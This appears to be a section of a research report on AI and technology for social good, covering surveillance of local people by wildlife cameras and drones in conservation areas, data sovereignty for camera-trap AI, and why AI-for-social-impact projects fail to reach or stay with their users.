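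To estimate the failure rate, researchers would need a list of systems in use and permission to audit every system in a random sample from it. McKinsey's library can't serve as the list because it counts types of use, not individual deployments. The sample would also have to be fairly large. If auditors examined 60 systems and found no serious faults, up to about 5% of all deployments could still have one.

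## What residents of conservation areas report about surveillance

Most evidence of how wildlife cameras and drones affect people living around parks comes from studies that ask them, because parks keep no records of these people comparable to the hospital records used to audit Optum's algorithm. One of the most detailed studies took place around Corbett Tiger Reserve in northern India.

### The forest around Corbett

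Trishant Simlai, a social scientist at the University of Cambridge, did 14 months of fieldwork there between October 2018 and December 2019. He used ethnography, in which a researcher spends a long time among people, watches what they do and talks with them about it. The university says he interviewed 270 residents, including many women from nearby villages. He and his colleague Chris Sandbrook published the findings in 2024 as *The Gendered Forest*.

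The women have a legal right to gather firewood and other produce from the forest. They also value it as a place away from their villages, where domestic violence and alcoholism are widespread. In the forest they can smoke, talk about their families and sing. Down To Earth's *Wildlife camera traps monitoring local women altering how they experience forest* reports that they aren't allowed to sing in their villages or homes except at ceremonies.

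The reserve uses camera traps to count tigers and to identify animals that may have attacked someone. Staff also put cameras in the outer zones, where some human activity is legal. A local activist told Mongabay India that nobody asks the women for consent or tells them where the cameras are (*Privacy concerns rise as wildlife surveillance tech watches people*, 2023). Some forest staff exaggerated, saying the devices could "watch and hear everything".

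One woman told Simlai that near a camera she felt as if she were stealing, even when she was only picking up dead wood. An earlier essay, *Negotiating The Gaze* (Simlai, 2019), describes two women legally collecting firewood. One said "He hit me last night", and the other told her to be quiet because there was a camera nearby.

Keeping quiet in this forest is dangerous, because noise warns tigers and elephants that people are coming. One woman said that a tigress with cubs might attack if surprised. Other women avoid the cameras by walking deeper into the forest, where thick vegetation makes it easier to run into an elephant. A tiger later killed one of the women Simlai had interviewed, but no published account shows that a camera played a part in her death.

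In the worst incident, in 2017, a camera on the edge of the reserve photographed an autistic woman relieving herself near a village without toilets. She was a Dalit, a member of the group at the bottom of India's caste hierarchy. Local men working for the forest department shared the picture on WhatsApp and Facebook. People from her village set cameras on fire and, according to The Free Press Journal's *Uttrakhand*, threatened to burn down a forest station. NDTV's *Male gaze now in forest* reports that activists and people who gather forest produce told the researchers that some staff secretly put cameras in the dry stream beds women use to enter the forest.

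Several times, staff deliberately flew drones close to women of the Van Gujjars, a pastoralist community, as they carried home firewood and grass. The frightened women dropped their loads and ran for cover. The drone operators were all men from privileged castes. They asked the headman's permission before flying over villages where most people were from privileged groups, but arrived unannounced in villages of marginalised groups.

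Many local men approved of the cameras because women spent less time in the forest and came home sooner. Some regularly asked to see the pictures of their wives.

### What an ethnography can establish

Ethnography is good for finding harms that nobody thought to measure. A questionnaire about wildlife cameras would be unlikely to include a question about singing, and a researcher who didn't know why women sing would not have seen that staying silent puts them at risk.

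Parts of the study also rest on Simlai's own observations and what staff told him, not only on residents' suspicions. He watched how the drone team treated different villages. He saw a forest officer call two men in a picture, both from a marginalised community, criminals because of their clothes, even though staff told the officer that the department had hired the men to dig a canal. Some staff told Simlai that they made false claims about the drones to create an "atmosphere of terror". They had little reason to invent this, so it is better evidence of intent than the testimony of a woman who ran from a drone. She is the best witness to its effect on her, but she can't know why the pilot flew it at her.

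Simlai's 270 interviewees were not a random sample, so the study can't show how common these experiences are, what share of women avoid cameras, or whether Corbett is typical of Indian reserves. It also can't show that animal attacks have increased. Suppose, hypothetically, that animals attacked four women a year before the cameras arrived and six a year afterwards. Such small numbers vary so much from year to year that a researcher would need about 20 years of records from each period to have a good chance of detecting the change. Finding out whether women sing less near cameras would be quicker, but the obvious method, hiding sound recorders in the forest, would subject them to more surveillance.

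### The officials and the Supreme Court

Saket Badola, the reserve's field director, called the allegations "absurd" in The Independent's *Wildlife camera traps used to spy on and harass women*. He said that staff flew drones mainly for rescues and to track animals approaching villages, and that no villager had complained since the cameras arrived in 2006. He argued that people would have reported the claims if they were true. The authorities put Badola in charge of investigating his own reserve. No findings appear to be public.

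The lack of formal complaints is weak evidence that nothing was wrong, particularly since villagers had burned cameras. Simlai told Mongabay India that if a woman from a marginalised group complained, officials would first ask what she was doing in the forest. Officials responded to the study by questioning how women had got into areas they said were closed to the public, which suggests he is right.

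A senior forest official also accused Simlai of breaking the terms of his research permit by not sharing sensitive findings. Simlai says the permit was for a separate study of forest staff, and that he didn't need permission to interview people in villages outside the reserve.

He agrees that the press sensationalised his work. Some headlines implied that the state had ordered cameras and drones to be used to spy on people, though he says his paper never used the word "spy". The university's own announcement probably added to this impression, since it said that local government was deliberately misusing the technology to keep watch on women. The published accounts support a narrower conclusion, that some staff abused the equipment and there were no clear rules to stop them. Rajiv Bhartari, a former director of the reserve, doesn't think anyone ever put up a camera to photograph people, but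 he says the pictures could always be misused, and he urged officials to look into the findings.

Simlai petitioned India's Supreme Court, arguing that unregulated surveillance violated the constitutional rights to equality and to privacy and dignity (Shrivastava, 2026, *Wildlife Surveillance & Tribal Privacy*). Existing government guidelines explain how to monitor wildlife, but not how to notify people, get their consent or remove them from pictures. His lawyers asked for guidelines and a high-level committee rather than a ban.

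On 20 March 2026 the court declined to hear the case and told him to take his proposed guidelines to the environment ministry and other authorities. His lawyers said he had already written to the authorities and received no reply. One of the judges, Joymalya Bagchi, said that forest guards could not protect wildlife alone and needed technology, including drones if necessary. The court did not rule on the petition's main argument, that the surveillance was unlawful.

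### How often cameras photograph people

Corbett may be an extreme case, but camera traps photograph people nearly everywhere. *Human Bycatch* (Sandbrook, Luque-Lora and Adams, 2018) surveyed researchers who had published studies using camera traps. The 235 who replied, about a quarter of those contacted, had projects in 65 countries. Of the respondents, 90.1% said that their latest project had photographed at least one person, and 91.9% said that they had not set out to do so. The title borrows the fishing term for unwanted catch.

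The 90% figure counts projects, so it doesn't mean that most pictures show people. In 41% of projects, people appeared in some pictures, but in fewer than 1% of the total. In about 23% of projects, they appeared in at least 10% of pictures.

Only 8.1% of projects had set out to photograph people, but 44.3% of respondents had used pictures of people doing something illegal. The respondents themselves judged what was illegal, and such judgements can be unreliable, as the mistake over the canal diggers at Corbett shows.

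Sandbrook and colleagues surveyed researchers who use cameras, and about three-quarters of the projects had at least one camera moved, covered, damaged or stolen. The reason researchers gave most often was fear of what might happen to the pictures (66.5%), followed by people wanting to sell or reuse the camera (53.9%). These are the researchers' guesses, since the survey did not include the people photographed. Sandbrook and colleagues also searched 1,265 published papers and found that 83 mentioned the theft of cameras and two mentioned privacy.

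Telling local people about a project made no detectable difference to how often someone interfered with the cameras. People might not trust what researchers tell them, or some teams may have told them about the project only after losing cameras, which would hide any benefit. Of the respondents who had told local people, 12.3% said they had asked permission.

Koustubh Sharma works for the Snow Leopard Trust, a conservation charity. His team's cameras in Kyrgyzstan photographed a man carrying a gun where hunting was forbidden. The law required the team to hand over the picture, and as a result the whole community lost its yearly conservation bonus, a considerable sum. In 2020 Sharma and colleagues published a code of conduct that asks researchers to seek communities' consent on land those communities control, explain the legal consequences of being photographed, and avoid later using pictures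 of people for new purposes. The journal Oryx now includes the code in its ethical standards for authors.

Mordecai Ogada, a Kenyan ecologist, calls such requests for consent cosmetic because he thinks nobody would agree to strangers putting a camera near their home. Sharma's experience suggests that some people would. Villagers who feared that cameras on a mountain could see into their houses stopped worrying once his team showed them the pictures. If Ogada is right about other places, researchers have good reason to ask there, because residents would refuse.

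### What AI adds

None of the incidents at Corbett depended on AI. An ordinary camera took the photograph, and men with access to its pictures shared it. People flew the drones and chose whom to fly them at. AI featured only in the drone team's false claim to villagers that its drones could recognise faces and were linked to their identity cards. This claim probably frightened people as much as a real system would have.

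Automatic recognition makes it much faster to find people in camera-trap pictures. If a park's cameras take 100,000 pictures a month and 1% of them show somebody, staff would need about 56 hours to look through them all at two seconds a picture, and few parks could spare the time. Software could sort them in about three hours at the speed Fergus measured on a desktop computer with a powerful graphics card. Staff could then look at the 1,000 pictures of people in half an hour. Until now, most people in camera-trap pictures have had some protection because nobody had time to look for them.

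Live alerts also remove the delay, so staff know who is in the forest now and can go and confront them. Fergus's software lets a project add "person" to its list of alerts, and each alert sends the original picture to everyone on the mailing list. If the 2017 camera had worked this way, everyone on the list would have received the photograph of the woman.

Corbett's system could detect people but not identify them. The drone team lied when it said the system could match faces to identity cards. Such matching would be much worse, because it would let a park build up a record of each woman's visits.

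AI can also protect people's privacy, since software that detects people in pictures can blur them or delete the pictures. Sandbrook and colleagues mention that Canada's national parks have rules for deleting pictures of people as soon as someone has classified them. Software could delete the pictures before anyone sees them, but at Corbett this would have helped only if the camera itself had deleted the picture, because local staff had access to the images. A park that uses its cameras to catch poachers is unlikely to choose this setting.

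### Around Kruger and Murchison Falls

The surveillance around South Africa's Kruger National Park is mainly meant to catch poachers. The Pulitzer Center's *The War on Poaching Has Gone Full Tech Dystopia* (2026) quotes a woman, under the pseudonym Anika, who passes cameras near a college outside the park. She says the system scans every vehicle and has logged her truck twice. She now wonders whether driving to a meeting about land rights would get her number plate flagged, and says people begin to censor their own movements. A community leader nearby said the tighter security had made some residents feel "safer and freer", but complained that residents never hear what happens to suspects after questioning.

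The reporters also describe much worse abuses. They cite research published in 2022 by the geographer Mbuelo Laura Mashau, in which 88.7% of the residents surveyed in the village of Justicia and 98.7% in Huntingdon reported armed raids on homes. Residents described helicopters flying low over their roofs before a raid, and security forces torturing suspects. These accounts go back as much as a decade and concern violence by armed men rather than the effects of recognition software. The evidence about newer, automated surveillance is much thinner, and consists mainly of a few people's descriptions of how it feels to live with it.

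Johan Jooste, the retired general who designed Kruger's anti-poaching strategy, defended it as necessary. He said that poaching was so severe that it might already be too late to save the park's rhinos, and that rangers needed military training to survive daily encounters with armed gangs. He also said that rangers followed rules of engagement and respected local people. A spokesperson for Kruger said that South African National Parks was unaware of the allegations and had jurisdiction only inside the park. This leaves unclear who is keeping records of vehicles on public roads.

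Kruger has lost many rhinos to poaching, which is a strong reason to treat it as an emergency. But Kuiper and colleagues found no evidence that cameras there had reduced poaching. The park would have a better answer to people like Anika if it could show that the cameras save rhinos.

A later version of the Pulitzer Center investigation says conditions around Kruger have reportedly improved. Annette Hübschle, a researcher who has studied the area for years, cautions that the security infrastructure is still in place. She also says recent cuts in foreign aid have ended good community programmes, shifting the emphasis back to force.

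The same investigation covers Uganda's Murchison Falls National Park, where rangers tested PAWS. Ugandan prosecutors use location records from EarthRanger, the live-map program, to place suspects at the scene of an offence. In principle, these records could also protect people. A 20-year-old herder from a village bordering the park told the reporters that rangers arrested him on his family's land in December 2025, accused him of entering the park and beat him. His father says a court released him for lack of evidence. The rangers' location records might have shown where the arrest took place, if his lawyer could have obtained them.

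The Uganda Wildlife Authority denies spying on communities. Its head of prosecutions says it treats information from outside the park as confidential and that only criminals need to worry. But the women around Corbett had good reason to worry even though they were entitled to collect firewood.

Critics also object that surveillance distracts from bigger threats to wildlife. *Automating violence?* (Parris-Piper, Dressler and colleagues, 2022) examines partnerships between technology companies, conservation groups and government on the Philippine island of Palawan. The researchers argue that cameras and sensors make it easier to police Indigenous people who hunt or farm in the forest, while oil palm plantations and nickel mines destroy far more of it. They acknowledge that their cases show a potential for harm rather than clear cause and effect. But the argument about priorities doesn't depend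 on proof of harm, because even a camera that works well won't stop a company with a permit to clear forest.

### Where the pictures go

Who can see a picture depends partly on where it is sent. Data sovereignty means that the people or organisations the data concern have real control over them, including where they go and who may use them. Fergus explains what this means for camera traps by describing Conservation AI, a service that his group at Liverpool John Moores University ran and has since closed.

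Cameras in South Africa, Uganda, Kenya and Britain emailed their pictures to the service. Servers in Britain identified the animals and sent back alerts, so the partner organisations didn't need a powerful computer or anyone to maintain it. But every picture from Africa left the continent, including pictures of people. The cameras also sent pictures of people who stole them. Each partner had to approve the arrangement, and the team blurred or removed people as the partner wished. No partner refused outright, but several organisations decided against the service after a first meeting. Fergus thinks that sending pictures abroad may have been one reason.

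In all four countries, pictures of identifiable people count as personal data, and the law restricts their transfer abroad. Kenya's law also allows the authorities to require that data be processed inside the country. Pictures of animals can be sensitive too, because a stream of dated rhino pictures from known cameras would show poachers where the animals are as the pictures come in.

When the service closed, its users had to find a replacement. Three of them, two in Kenya and one in Wales, moved to Trap Tracker RT, Fergus's system for an organisation's own computer. He therefore has an interest in the comparison, but his main point also applies to his own software if it is installed carelessly. Moving the model to a local computer doesn't by itself keep the pictures local. That depends on how they travel from the camera to the computer, and from there to a ranger's phone.

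| Set-up | Who outside the organisation handles incoming pictures | Who handles alerts |
|---|---|---|
| Hosted service, such as Conservation AI | An email provider, then a server abroad | The server abroad and an email provider |
| Own computer, with pictures arriving by email | An email provider | An email provider |
| Own computer, with cameras sending files over the site's own network | Nobody | A mail server that the organisation chooses |

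In the second set-up, the model runs in the park office, but every picture still passes through an email company's servers, which may be in another country. In the third, an alert with a picture attached may still pass through a mobile network or an email provider on its way to a ranger's phone. Fergus plans to add an option to send a short text instead, so that the picture can stay on site.

To have this control, the organisation must keep a computer running, with reliable power, updates and backups, and secure it against intruders. Cameras that use the public mobile network also need a private mobile network, an encrypted connection or a carefully protected opening to the internet to reach that computer. Many conservation groups are short of money and trained staff, and Fergus recommends self-hosting mainly to those that already manage some of their own computers or have a partner who can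 help.

His software's web interface has no login, so anyone who can use the computer can open the pictures. This is a serious weakness if the people in them live nearby. At Corbett, the woman was harmed when men who worked in her own area and had access to the camera's pictures shared her photograph. No foreign server was involved. A distant service that blurred people before returning the pictures might have protected her better, provided that local staff couldn't see the originals.

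Sovereignty for a park authority is therefore different from sovereignty for the residents. Fergus accepts that local control doesn't determine what the pictures are used for, but he argues that it at least lets an organisation accountable to local people decide who gets alerts and how long to keep pictures. This is a good argument for the community forest association in Nairobi that uses his software, but a weaker one for a forest department that a Dalit woman would be afraid to complain to.

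### Communities that do their own monitoring

Some Indigenous communities use the same kinds of technology to watch outsiders. In a reserve in the Brazilian state of Acre, 21 Indigenous agroforestry agents use AI to help fight deforestation. A forecasting tool built by Microsoft and the Brazilian non-profit Imazon ranks the reserve among the five at greatest risk. One of the agents, Siã Shanenawa, told Mongabay that his people are safer when they know that somebody is invading their land, taking wood, hunting or lighting a fire nearby.

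Here, the people warned of an invasion are the ones it would harm. The satellite pictures used to track deforestation are also less intrusive, since they show cleared land rather than faces. If a community used camera traps instead, it would have to decide who could see the pictures, and women might still have reason to fear some of those people. The Mongabay report doesn't say whether deforestation in the reserve has fallen.

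Evictions have driven many Van Gujjars out of the forests. Although Van Gujjar women ran from drones at Corbett, Simlai says that the community is now using drones, satellite pictures and GPS to map the land it once used, so that it can claim it back under India's Forest Rights Act. The community wants these pictures and decides what the drones fly over.

Hindou Oumarou Ibrahim, a member of the Mbororo people of Chad and a former chair of the UN Permanent Forum on Indigenous Issues, wrote a study of AI's opportunities and dangers for Indigenous peoples, which the forum discussed at its 2026 session. In it, she recognises that AI can help communities detect fires, illegal mining and polluted water, and predict the effects of climate change. Herders in Chad already combine their own maps with satellite data and predictive tools to anticipate droughts and secure routes for their animals.

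Ibrahim also warns that drones and mapping tools can reveal the location of sacred or ecologically important sites if nobody consults the community first. She is also concerned that AI needs energy, water and minerals, many of which come from on or near Indigenous land, so a community can lose land to the AI industry even if it never uses the technology. Her condition for using AI is free, prior and informed consent, which means that a community can refuse a project before it starts.

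In a commentary for Mongabay, McKalee Steen, a citizen of the Cherokee Nation, and Magali de Bruyn define Indigenous digital sovereignty as an Indigenous nation's right to govern the collection, ownership and use of its data. This right covers much more than keeping pictures on a local computer, because the nation decides whether anyone collects the data at all. Their examples include a sea-ice forecasting service led by Alaska Natives.

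Communities often lack the money to pay for their own systems, and may have to use someone else's or go without. Lars Ailo Bongo, who leads a laboratory on AI for the Sámi people of northern Europe, says there are Sámi developers who want to do the work, but Sámi organisations can't afford to hire them. He also warns against outside funding that leaves Indigenous people as a small minority partner.

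### The IUCN resolution

The International Union for Conservation of Nature (IUCN), whose members include governments and conservation groups, addressed the issue at its 2025 congress in Abu Dhabi. Sandbrook helped to draft a resolution on AI. The University of Cambridge says more than 30 member organisations proposed it, and the university's *Social and Political Implications of Conservation Technology* reports that more than 95% of members supported it.

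The IUCN (2025) resolution recognises that AI can help with monitoring and detecting threats. It also lists possible harms, including biased algorithms, violations of people's rights, threats to data sovereignty, and heavy use of energy and water. It asks the IUCN's leaders to set up a working group, including Indigenous organisations, to write a policy on AI in conservation and guidelines for responsible use. The IUCN's members would review the drafts before its council adopted them "as soon as possible", with no fixed deadline.

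Sandbrook is now working with the IUCN to put the resolution into practice, but the policy does not appear to have been published by early December 2026. It could influence what conservation groups and their funders consider acceptable, although it would not have the force of the national law that Simlai sought. It would also need to cover more than AI to prevent another case like Corbett, because the camera that took the photograph there did not need AI.

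## What builders, partner organisations and funders say about why projects fail

ARMMAN's calls and Penda's alerts reached their intended users. Many other projects end before they reach users, or soon after a first test. Majumdar and colleagues write that 72% of projects in the field never leave research and development, but that figure isn't based on a count of projects.

Bankhwal and colleagues surveyed about 60 experts from non-profits, foundations, companies, universities and governments in 17 countries. Of those who answered, 72% (some 43 people) said that most efforts so far had concentrated on research and innovation rather than on adoption and scaling. Majumdar and colleagues quote this figure as a share of projects, but it is a share of experts, who could hold that opinion whether 51% or 95% of projects stay in the laboratory. Majumdar and colleagues also write that 55% of projects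 receive less than $250,000, but Bankhwal and colleagues counted foundation grants, and one project can have several.

Two interview studies recorded what became of particular projects, and their results differ widely. Majumdar and colleagues list 38 projects and mark 23 of them (61%) as deployed. *Come to us first* (Lin, Karusala and colleagues, 2024) found that only 2 of 14 had reached deployment. Neither list is a random sample. Majumdar and colleagues found their interviewees through published papers, so they probably missed many ideas that were abandoned before publication. Some of the 14 projects were still running and may have reached users later. These studies are therefore much more useful for understanding why projects fail than for estimating how often they do.

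### Papers, students and maintenance

Majumdar and colleagues interviewed 26 researchers for about 40 minutes each between March and August 2025, then sorted the answers into themes. The interviewees described 33 projects, and the team added five of its own.

Most of the interviewees work at universities, where careers depend on publishing often in competitive venues. One said that a doctoral student's peers may publish three papers a year while the student spends months on engineering "with no clear roadmap to getting a paper". Reviewers also expect new methods. Another researcher used to "smuggle" field projects into AI conferences by writing a methods paper and presenting the fieldwork as an application, which meant working on technical improvements that the project didn't need. One of the paper's authors admits to adding trivial theorems to satisfy reviewers. When such additions end up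 in the software, the partner organisation has more to maintain.

Even a good system can fail when people leave. Students graduate and nobody takes over their code. Many partners rely on volunteers or short-term staff, so the people who learned to use the tool soon move on. One researcher spent a year and a half waiting for a hospital contact who had stopped answering emails, then found another hospital and applied for a federal grant with it within three months. Another team took six months to discover that its partner had never collected the data the project depended on.

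The HIV prevention project that used an algorithm to choose peer leaders got further. Social work researchers recruited the homeless young people and ran the programme at drop-in centres, using their own grants. A researcher on the project thought the centres would have loved it to continue, but they couldn't provide it themselves, and the algorithm was no use to them without people to run the training. Majumdar and colleagues still list the project as deployed, so "deployed" in their list doesn't mean that a service lasted.

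In the other case, researchers who had worked on AI for wildlife conservation gave conservation organisations grants to hire people to maintain the software. The organisations couldn't manage it, and the researchers' students were busy with their own research. The researcher who described this said a very sophisticated deployment would need software contracts worth millions of dollars, which no university could take on. Larger deployments had worked when a company supported them.

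Some projects should stop. The same researcher recalled a senior official who was enthusiastic about AI for protecting wildlife, but the rangers said they needed better shoes and guns, because the poachers were better armed. If the rangers were right, dropping the project was a good decision, and a count of undeployed systems would wrongly record it as a failure.

### What partner organisations gave and got

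*Come to us first* is based on interviews, held between August and October 2023, with 16 current or former staff of non-profits, international bodies and government agencies. Half of them were in India, Kenya, Chile or Colombia. The researchers wrote to 50 organisations, heard back from 14, and found more interviewees through those contacts.

These people hoped for different things depending on how they had become involved. Seven had started the project themselves, usually because they had a problem and wanted working software to solve it. One expected at least a basic product and asked, "otherwise, what's the point?" Four had been assigned to the project by their employers and hoped it would reduce their manual work. Outside technology teams had approached the other five, who were more interested in lasting relationships, new ideas, or a famous university's name on their next funding application.

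One partner organisation measured grass at about a thousand points so that a model could learn to judge grassland from satellite data. Another obtained government and ethical approval to collect images for estimating malnutrition in children. Staff on a maternal health project had to persuade people who feared scams to give their phone numbers. Partners also caught technical mistakes. When a student team reported accuracy above 90%, a government project manager suspected overfitting, meaning that the model had learned the quirks of its training examples and would do worse on new ones.

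In return, they mostly got papers, presentations and publicity. The grassland project lost its technical support when the funding ended after a year. A project on Indigenous languages produced publications, but the partner cared about how many people in the community used the model. Another organisation submitted several ideas to a technology company, which chose one that wasn't the organisation's priority and paid for three months of help from a student team. The team published its model, but nobody put it into use.

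Many interviewees still called these projects worthwhile. Some had come to understand their problem better, and others thought the publicity would help them raise money. These benefits may be real, but organisations that depend on outside teams for their next grant also have a reason to focus on the positives.

One of the two deployed systems was a chatbot that answered farmers' questions, and the other helped government agencies detect misinformation during elections. Both partners had started the project, helped choose the solution and secured training for their staff, all of which Lin and colleagues recommend. But partners had started seven of the 14 projects, and five of those seven were not deployed. If it made no difference who started a project, there would still be about a 23% chance that both deployed projects were among those seven. These numbers are therefore only weak evidence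 for letting partners choose the problem, though there are other good reasons to do so.

### What funders ask for

The evidence on funders comes from 35 public documents that Lin, Kawakami and colleagues (2026) analysed in *Funding AI for Good*. They found these documents, 19 calls for proposals and 16 grant announcements, through web searches in English. The documents were published between 2017 and 2025 by 23 funders and cover about $410 million. The researchers looked for recurring themes and did not count how often each appeared. Their study shows what funders tell applicants, but not how they choose among applicants or what their staff think in private.

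Funders that expected applicants to involve the people affected mostly meant consulting them late in the project. Google asked applicants to its AI Impact Challenge to identify the partners and experts "needed for implementation", when the problem and the tool are usually already settled. UNICEF's Innovation Fund looked for profit-making start-ups with a working prototype and did not mention engaging with communities. Many funders offered technical training or computing power, but none of the 35 documents offered training in working with communities.

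A few funders asked for much more. For a mental health data prize in Africa, the Wellcome Trust required each team to include people who had lived with mental health problems, and gave community engagement 10% of the marks. Science Foundation Ireland required a "Societal Impact Champion" on each team to help identify the problem and check that it was real. Such rules can force a conversation early on, although under Wellcome's scheme a team could score nothing for engagement and still get 90% of the marks.

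Funders' support lasted between three months and five years, with a median of 18 months. Few funders offered support for the period after deployment. Google asked applicants how they would sustain their work after the grant, but didn't say whether Google would help. In a call for climate projects, the Canadian and Swedish development agencies expected applicants to find their own funding for work after the grant.

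Funders of other development work behave in similar ways. For *Commissioning development*, Saha, Bartindale and colleagues interviewed eight people who make decisions about such projects. According to Lin and colleagues' summary, communities seldom had a part in grant decisions, and funders did not require applicants to involve them. The funders had trouble reaching local people and overestimated how well they understood local conditions. Scaling Community of Practice's *How Funder Practices Affect Funding Recipients* reports that organisations receiving development grants, mostly in poorer countries, also complain that they often lack flexible, longer-term money. Short grants and distant decisions probably harm software that needs constant upkeep more than they would a one-off purchase.

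### The cost of an unfinished project

None of these studies measured the harm done by projects that stopped, but the interviews suggest several kinds, of which lost staff time is the most certain. If a partner lends one person for one day a week over a year and a half, it loses about 78 days of work, or nearly four months of full-time work. One researcher pointed out that this work isn't in the partner staff's job descriptions and that nobody pays them for it.

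A research team may still have people's personal data after a project ends. A woman who gives her phone number to a health programme, for example, accepts some risk to her privacy in return for a service she may never receive. A researcher told Majumdar and colleagues that schools and local governments are wary of academics because earlier collaborations led to leaks and bad press.

A project can also raise hopes that nobody can meet. A staff member at the organisation behind the farmers' chatbot worried about offering similar systems after disasters, because people would expect rescue and the organisation might not be able to provide it. Someone who waits for a reply from an abandoned service may lose time they could have spent finding help elsewhere.

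Losing a tool may do the most damage when the tool was useful, as Conservation AI was to the groups that had to replace it. If a clinic stops keeping its own list of patients to follow up because software ranks them, and the software stops working two years later, the clinic may have lost both the list and the people who knew how to keep it. That would leave patients worse off than if the project had never started. A pilot that fails in its first month does much less harm. None of the interview studies followed a service through this kind of withdrawal, so it is unclear how often it happens.

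Later projects also suffer when researchers leave after publishing. One researcher said partners distrust academics because they feel "you just come and get a paper, and then you're gone".

### Who blames whom

Researchers and partners agree that researchers are rewarded for papers rather than for keeping a system running, that grants are too short, and that partners should help choose the problem. The researchers' account is fairly convincing because they are admitting faults in their own profession. On other points, each group tends to attribute the difficulty to others.

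| | Researchers | Partner staff | Funders' documents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing the problem | Partners' managers approve AI that front-line staff don't want | Funders and technology teams choose without asking them | Several present AI as the solution without saying whom it would help |
| Data | Partners don't have it or won't share it | They collect it, clean it and get permission to share it | Google wants applicants to have a plan for getting it |
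| After the grant | They hope partners will take over | They need money and training to do so | Applicants should find the money |

The last row shows why projects can end even when everyone involved wants them to continue. A researcher hopes to impress the partner enough that it will maintain the tool. The partner has no engineers and expects the research team to bring funding, but the funder has told both of them to look for it elsewhere.

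Some accusations are hard to assess because only one side has given its account. One of Majumdar's co-authors described a forecast of locust swarms that the team shelved after an official at the partner organisation doubted its value. The co-author thought the official was guarding an area of personal expertise. That may be true, but the forecast may also have been no better than what the organisation already had, and nobody interviewed the official.

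An organisation that seems slow to adopt AI may have considered it and decided against it. Ali, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) interviewed 15 AI and technology specialists, 11 of them in environmental organisations, for *AI Adoption Across Mission-Driven Organizations*. They found many ordinary obstacles, including scattered data, a lack of in-house skills and dependence on vendors. The interviewees also said that concerns about sustainability, neutrality or the trust of local communities could lead an organisation to limit AI or reject it. A humanitarian agency that must stay neutral in a war, for instance, has good reason to be careful about whose software handles its data.

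### Whether the proposed remedies would work

Using a simpler model is the easiest remedy. The election project used linear regression because a more advanced tool would have needed highly trained analysts to support it. The one-page decision tree for German jobseekers showed that a simple model can be nearly as accurate as a complex one. But no simple formula can recognise an antelope in a photograph, and a simpler algorithm would not have helped the drop-in centres, which lacked the means to run the programme itself.

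Some researchers would prefer to build on large, general-purpose models that many projects can share, which would reduce the work of building each system. Others told Majumdar and colleagues that partners trust a model more when it fits their specific problem. Sharing a model also makes a project dependent on its supplier, and Ali and colleagues found that organisations already see such dependence as an obstacle.

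Paying partners for their time would be fairer, and it would show funders the full cost of a project. But a poor organisation may then accept any project that covers a salary. An interviewee at an international organisation described the "perverse incentive of responding to the donor", which led the organisation to build a data platform full of features that the funder wanted. Payment would do more good if it began before anyone had decided to use AI. Researchers interviewed by Majumdar and colleagues recommend small early grants that let a research team and a partner look together for a problem worth solving. Such a grant should count as well spent even if they conclude that the partner needs something other than AI, such as shoes for its rangers.

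Money for maintenance addresses the most obvious gap, and a few sources exist, such as the Boring Fund for conservation technology. The failed grants to wildlife organisations show that money alone may not be enough. Skilled people are also hard to find. Bankhwal and colleagues cite a survey of more than 4,000 non-profits in which 40% said nobody in their organisation had any education in AI. A reserve set aside from the original grant also runs out. If a tool costs $50,000 a year to run, a fifth of a $250,000 grant would cover one year.

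Eventually a partner organisation, government or company has to pay for the tool from its ordinary budget. A health ministry should do that only if the tool would help patients more than the nurses the ministry could hire for the same money, and few projects have the evidence to show this. Companies can pay for longer than universities, but their priorities change too. One researcher's industry partner turned to generative AI after ChatGPT appeared and lost interest in their joint project.

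Several conferences already have special tracks that give researchers credit for useful but unoriginal work, and Majumdar and colleagues say that expectations there are shifting to allow for the trade-off between novelty and real-world relevance. This should mean fewer unnecessary theorems and more students willing to do fieldwork. It will do less for maintenance, because a team can still publish soon after launch and leave. One researcher said that a deployment may last "just enough to write a paper". To encourage maintenance, universities and conferences could give credit for reports on whether anyone still uses a system three years after launch. Another suggestion is to hand the engineering to undergraduates and master's students. This would free doctoral students for research but leave the code with people who graduate even sooner.

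To build trust, researchers recommend giving the partner something useful within the first few months, such as a chart or a simple analysis of its own data. The partner then has something to show for its time even if the project goes no further.

Studies of systems that survived suggest that projects still need many people even with these remedies. Dennison, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *Designing Culturally Aligned AI Systems For Social Good in Non-Western Contexts*, interviewed 17 developers and experts about eight systems in use in seven countries. They found that staff who corrected, adapted and checked the systems mattered more than technical expertise alone, and that large-scale adoption depended on the backing of institutions with authority. Two of the largest systems, a farming chatbot and a text message service for about 350,000 women in Africa, came from organisations with their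 own AI developers, which few non-profits could afford. The study covered only systems in use, so it can't show that failed projects lacked these advantages.

### The people nobody interviewed

Majumdar and colleagues interviewed 26 researchers, of whom 21 were in the United States, three in India and two in Europe. None was in Africa or Latin America, although 15 of the 38 projects took place in poorer regions. Majumdar and colleagues acknowledge that researchers there may face other problems, such as language barriers, the cost of travelling to conferences, or a foreign partner who takes their data and controls the publications. All the funders in *Funding AI for Good* are headquartered in rich countries. Bankhwal and colleagues report that, in a database of mostly American foundations, only 10% of grants for AI and development went to organisations in low- or middle-income countries between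 2018 and 2023.

No beneficiaries took part in any of these interview studies. Partner staff spoke for them, and the rangers' complaint about shoes and guns comes from a researcher who remembered it. A health programme's staff may know when its software stopped working, but they can't say whether a mother noticed that the messages had ended, or whom she asked for advice afterwards. Programmes that collect phone numbers could call some of these mothers and ask.

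## Who decides what counts as good, and what participation can change

Majumdar and colleagues don't count a project as AI for social impact unless the people it affects help to design it. One argument for this demand is that leaving those people out causes harm:

1. Developers lack local knowledge.
2. Choosing a problem and a target involves value judgements.
3. The people who suffer from a system's errors have no means of stopping it.
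4. So a project that leaves them out is more likely to do harm, and the harm will last longer.

The dark screening rooms in Thailand are an example of what developers can miss when they lack local knowledge. *Co-Producing AI* (2025) cites studies in which frontline users uncovered risks that developers might not have seen. But developers can also gain local knowledge without giving local people a say, for instance by visiting clinics or running their software on ordinary pictures. The lack of local knowledge is therefore a good reason to study a place, but a weaker reason to share decisions with the people who live there.

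Value judgements are harder to delegate to a researcher. Predicting patients' costs, for instance, treated an insurer's spending as a measure of their need. *Envisioning Communities* (Bondi, Xu and colleagues, 2021) describes a hypothetical design team that wants to stop poaching in a place where the community finds it acceptable to hunt elephants. More data would not settle that disagreement. One objection to consultation is that every project embeds somebody's values, so consulting people only changes whose values those are. Some aims are also barely contested. Few people would oppose reducing deaths in childbirth, but they are more likely to disagree about who should get priority when there aren't enough calls for everyone.

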